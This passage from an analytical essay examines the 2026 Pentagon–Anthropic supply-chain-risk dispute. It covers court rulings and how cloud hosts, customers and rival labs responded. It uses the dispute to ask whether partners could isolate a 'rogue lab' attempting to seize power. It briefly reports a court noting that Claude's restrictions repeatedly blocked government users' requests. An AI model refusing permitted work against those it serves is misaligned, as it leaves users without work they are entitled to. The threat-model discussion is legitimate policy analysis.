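Hegseth's ban of 27 February was the broadest measure. He wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This was a secondary sanction, aimed at an American company instead of a foreign country. Taken literally, it would have forced Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it, but Lin noted that the Pentagon could still have enforced it quietly by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it.

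The formal designations reached much less far. Hegseth used two laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| What the Pentagon may exclude | The company's products from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | Contracts with the company, and subcontracts that use it for the Pentagon's work |
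| Contractors' unrelated business | Not covered | Not covered |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Under either law, a company that uses Claude to write software for a missile system may have to stop, but it can still use Claude for its own payroll. A cloud host can keep renting chips to Anthropic.

Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment. She also held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges sided with the Pentagon under the other law. They noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic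 for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its opinions. The America First Policy Institute (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*) filed the only brief supporting the government in that court. It argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. In its petition, Anthropic says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending when Morse (2026) predicted, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s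 Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case. Until it does, contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk reported after the split rulings in the spring.

The D.C. Circuit's decision could also affect a host that wanted to cut off a rogue lab. If the lab's models ran inside military systems, suspending the lab would interrupt those systems. A government friendly to the lab's leaders might then call the host a supply-chain risk. The court hasn't considered such a case, but the technology trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has already made contractors' position more uncertain.

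### Why the hosts stayed

Microsoft, Google and Amazon kept offering Claude to customers outside defence work. Anthropic had responded to Hegseth's post by telling customers that he couldn't restrict their non-defence business. After the formal letter arrived, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The hosts acted on much the same reading of the law.

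Microsoft also went to court. It sells Claude and supplies the military, so it stood to lose directly from the designation. In a brief dated the day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given its contractors no time. Contractors would have to find every product that contained Claude, rebuild it and check that it still met their contracts. Microsoft agreed with Anthropic that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance and that machines should not be able to start a war by themselves. But it asked only for a pause, to allow an orderly transition or a negotiated settlement. It also warned that staying with Anthropic, even where the designation allowed it, would bring new risks and costs.

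No other host or rival lab filed a brief in its own name in the appeals court. Several of them belong to groups that filed together as Industry Trade Associations (2026). A joint brief makes it harder for an angry official to single out one company. The large law firms that Trump threatened in 2025 had the same reason to keep their names off briefs.

In the four-host game, Anthropic's conduct corresponds to an L of zero, because the hosts had nothing to lose from it. The game predicts that all of them stay, and they did. Hegseth's ban added a cost to staying, which depended on how likely the ban was to be enforced. Suppose a host earns 10 from Anthropic and 15 from the military. If it thinks the ban has a one-in-five chance of being enforced, staying costs it 3 on average, less than the 10 it would lose by dropping Anthropic, so it stays. It would drop Anthropic only if it thought the chance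 was above two in three. The chance probably never came close to that, because the ban had no legal basis.

A lawful ban of the same breadth would have been far more dangerous to Anthropic. It would have forced all hosts with military contracts, at the same time, to choose between those contracts and Anthropic, and a host that kept its contracts couldn't have taken over the business that another gave up. These hosts include SpaceX, a large military contractor that began renting chips to Anthropic that May. Anthropic would have been left with hosts that do no business with the American military, and few of those own enough chips.

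But a ban of this kind threatens the hosts only with the loss of government business, which the largest might be able to bear. The four hosts share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which had a ceiling of $9 billion over several years when it was awarded in 2022. Anthropic has since promised Google alone an average of more than $16 billion a year. The hosts have other federal contracts too, and few companies would choose to fight the Pentagon openly. Still, an order under sanctions law would give them a much stronger reason to withdraw, because it makes dealing with the target a crime.

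### What happened to Anthropic's money and computing

Lin blocked Hegseth's ban after 27 days. Anthropic's largest computing contracts, with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, all began after that, in April and May. Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's higher valuation weakened its claim of harm. Judge Lin replied that the valuation reflected her injunction, which had restored the status quo. She may well be right, so these deals don't show that a host would sign a ten-year contract while the ban was in force. But the designation in Washington remained in force throughout, so the hosts evidently didn't mind dealing with a company that the Pentagon officially called a security risk, as long as the law allowed it.

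Anthropic's revenue also grew quickly, reaching nearly $20 billion a year by early March, as projected from recent sales, up from about $14 billion a few weeks before. On 28 February, the day after Hegseth's post, Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American chart. The publicity had won Anthropic customers, much as Parler's ban rallied sympathisers to that company. Quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second. Anthropic nevertheless says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Both can be true if revenue would otherwise have grown even faster, but the estimate of lost business comes from Anthropic, which was suing over the designation.

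### Customers with government work left first

Federal agencies withdrew fastest. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. Lin found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had ordered an end to its use, most of them within hours. Unlike the hosts, the agencies didn't need to trust each other or agree on terms, because they all answered to the same president.

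The agencies' withdrawal didn't last. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA had begun to use it. Lin had suspended Trump's order by then, so the agencies were free to return. Even so, the government's own coalition had begun to backslide within two months because one member wanted something Anthropic was selling.

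Some defence contractors dropped Claude, while others said the effect on them would be small. Law firms advised contractors to reconsider their ties with Anthropic, and trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A few customers went further than the Pentagon's designations required. According to the court, one partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which neither designation covered. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns.

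These customers behaved differently from the hosts, probably because they had less to lose by leaving. A contractor that can easily switch models gains little by testing how far an illegal order will go, whereas a host with a contract worth tens of billions has good reason to pay lawyers to find out. Vague threats may therefore drive away a lab's small customers while its largest suppliers stay.

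The Pentagon needed far longer than those customers to leave, although it had strong reason to hurry. Its chief information officer gave it 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In July the Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to do so by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). The Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), about seven months after Hegseth's post. Customers who had built a rogue lab's models into important systems might need just as long, and their departure would then come too late to affect an attempt that lasted weeks.

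### Rival labs took the Pentagon's business

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's deadline passed. It said it shared Anthropic's limits and that the government should not have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Other AI companies signed agreements later. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

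In this part of the dispute, Anthropic was in the position of a host that refuses a customer on principle. The Pentagon was the customer, and OpenAI was the replacement supplier. The comparison covers only their commercial positions, since the Pentagon was asking for uses it considered lawful. When Google withdrew from Project Maven, it gave the Pentagon about nine months to find other suppliers. This time, OpenAI had signed before the weekend began, even though it said it agreed with Anthropic.

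OpenAI would answer that it gave up nothing, because its contract kept similar limits. Amodei disagreed, and in a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". If OpenAI's limits are as firm as it says, Anthropic's refusal cost it the Pentagon's business without changing what the Pentagon could do with AI. If Amodei was right, OpenAI's offer helped the Pentagon get around the refusal. Either way, Anthropic lost whatever bargaining power it had as soon as the Pentagon had another supplier, as Hegseth had told Anthropic's executives on 24 February.

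Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI tried to prevent this by signing an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their leaders to refuse the same demands. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that another would give in, and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. This describes an assurance game, in which public promises should help. But each lab also stood to gain a large customer if the others refused, which made the choice more like a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement between their leaders to refuse together might also have broken antitrust law. The letter didn't stop either company from working with the Pentagon. In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. Later, 38 employees of major AI companies filed one in the California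 case.

OpenAI's conduct is strong evidence that a lab will take business that a competitor has given up on principle, but much weaker evidence about whether a lab would help a rogue rival. If a lab tried to seize power, other labs would mostly be taking its customers, which would make it easier for those customers to leave. The danger comes from competitors that also rent out computing, such as Google and SpaceX, because they could replace a host that withdrew, as OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon.

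### How partners might treat a lab they feared

Much of the evidence fits the view that partners do only what the law requires and their own interests favour, which would mean that even a government can't easily isolate a lab. When the law conflicted with a company's opinions, the company usually followed the law. Microsoft objected to the designation but accepted that it would have to remove Claude from the affected military work if the designation stood. OpenAI also objected, but still signed with the Pentagon. The cloud hosts stayed with Anthropic where the law allowed it and they had a lot of money to make.

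However, the government never made a determined attempt to isolate Anthropic. It used procurement law, which doesn't cover a host's ordinary business with a lab, and its lawyers abandoned the one order that would have covered it. It also kept showing that it wanted Anthropic's products. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. A host that saw the government negotiating with a company it had just called a threat had little reason to think the ban would last. The case shows that a government can't isolate a lab with a legally weak order it only half supports. A lawful order that the whole government backed, against a lab it wanted to stop, would be very different.

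The other explanation is that partners stayed because they thought the punishment was unjust. Microsoft's brief, OpenAI's statements and the employees' letter all support this to some extent. For the hosts, though, principle and profit both favoured staying, so their behaviour can't show which mattered more. Suppose half of all hosts would serve any lab that pays, and the other half would drop a lab they believed was planning a coup. Both kinds would have kept serving Anthropic in 2026, so seeing a host stay would leave the chance that it would drop a rogue lab at one half.

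The dispute is better evidence of how partners respond to an accusation. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's real aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and Trump called it an out-of-control company that wanted to decide the country's fate. The president and defence secretary were, in effect, accusing a lab's leaders of usurping the government's authority. The partners didn't believe them, with good reason, since the quarrel was plainly about contract terms. But the leaders of a real rogue lab would also say that the government was punishing them for their principles. Partners who remembered 2026 might give them the benefit of the doubt, at least until they saw evidence that didn't come from the lab's political opponents.
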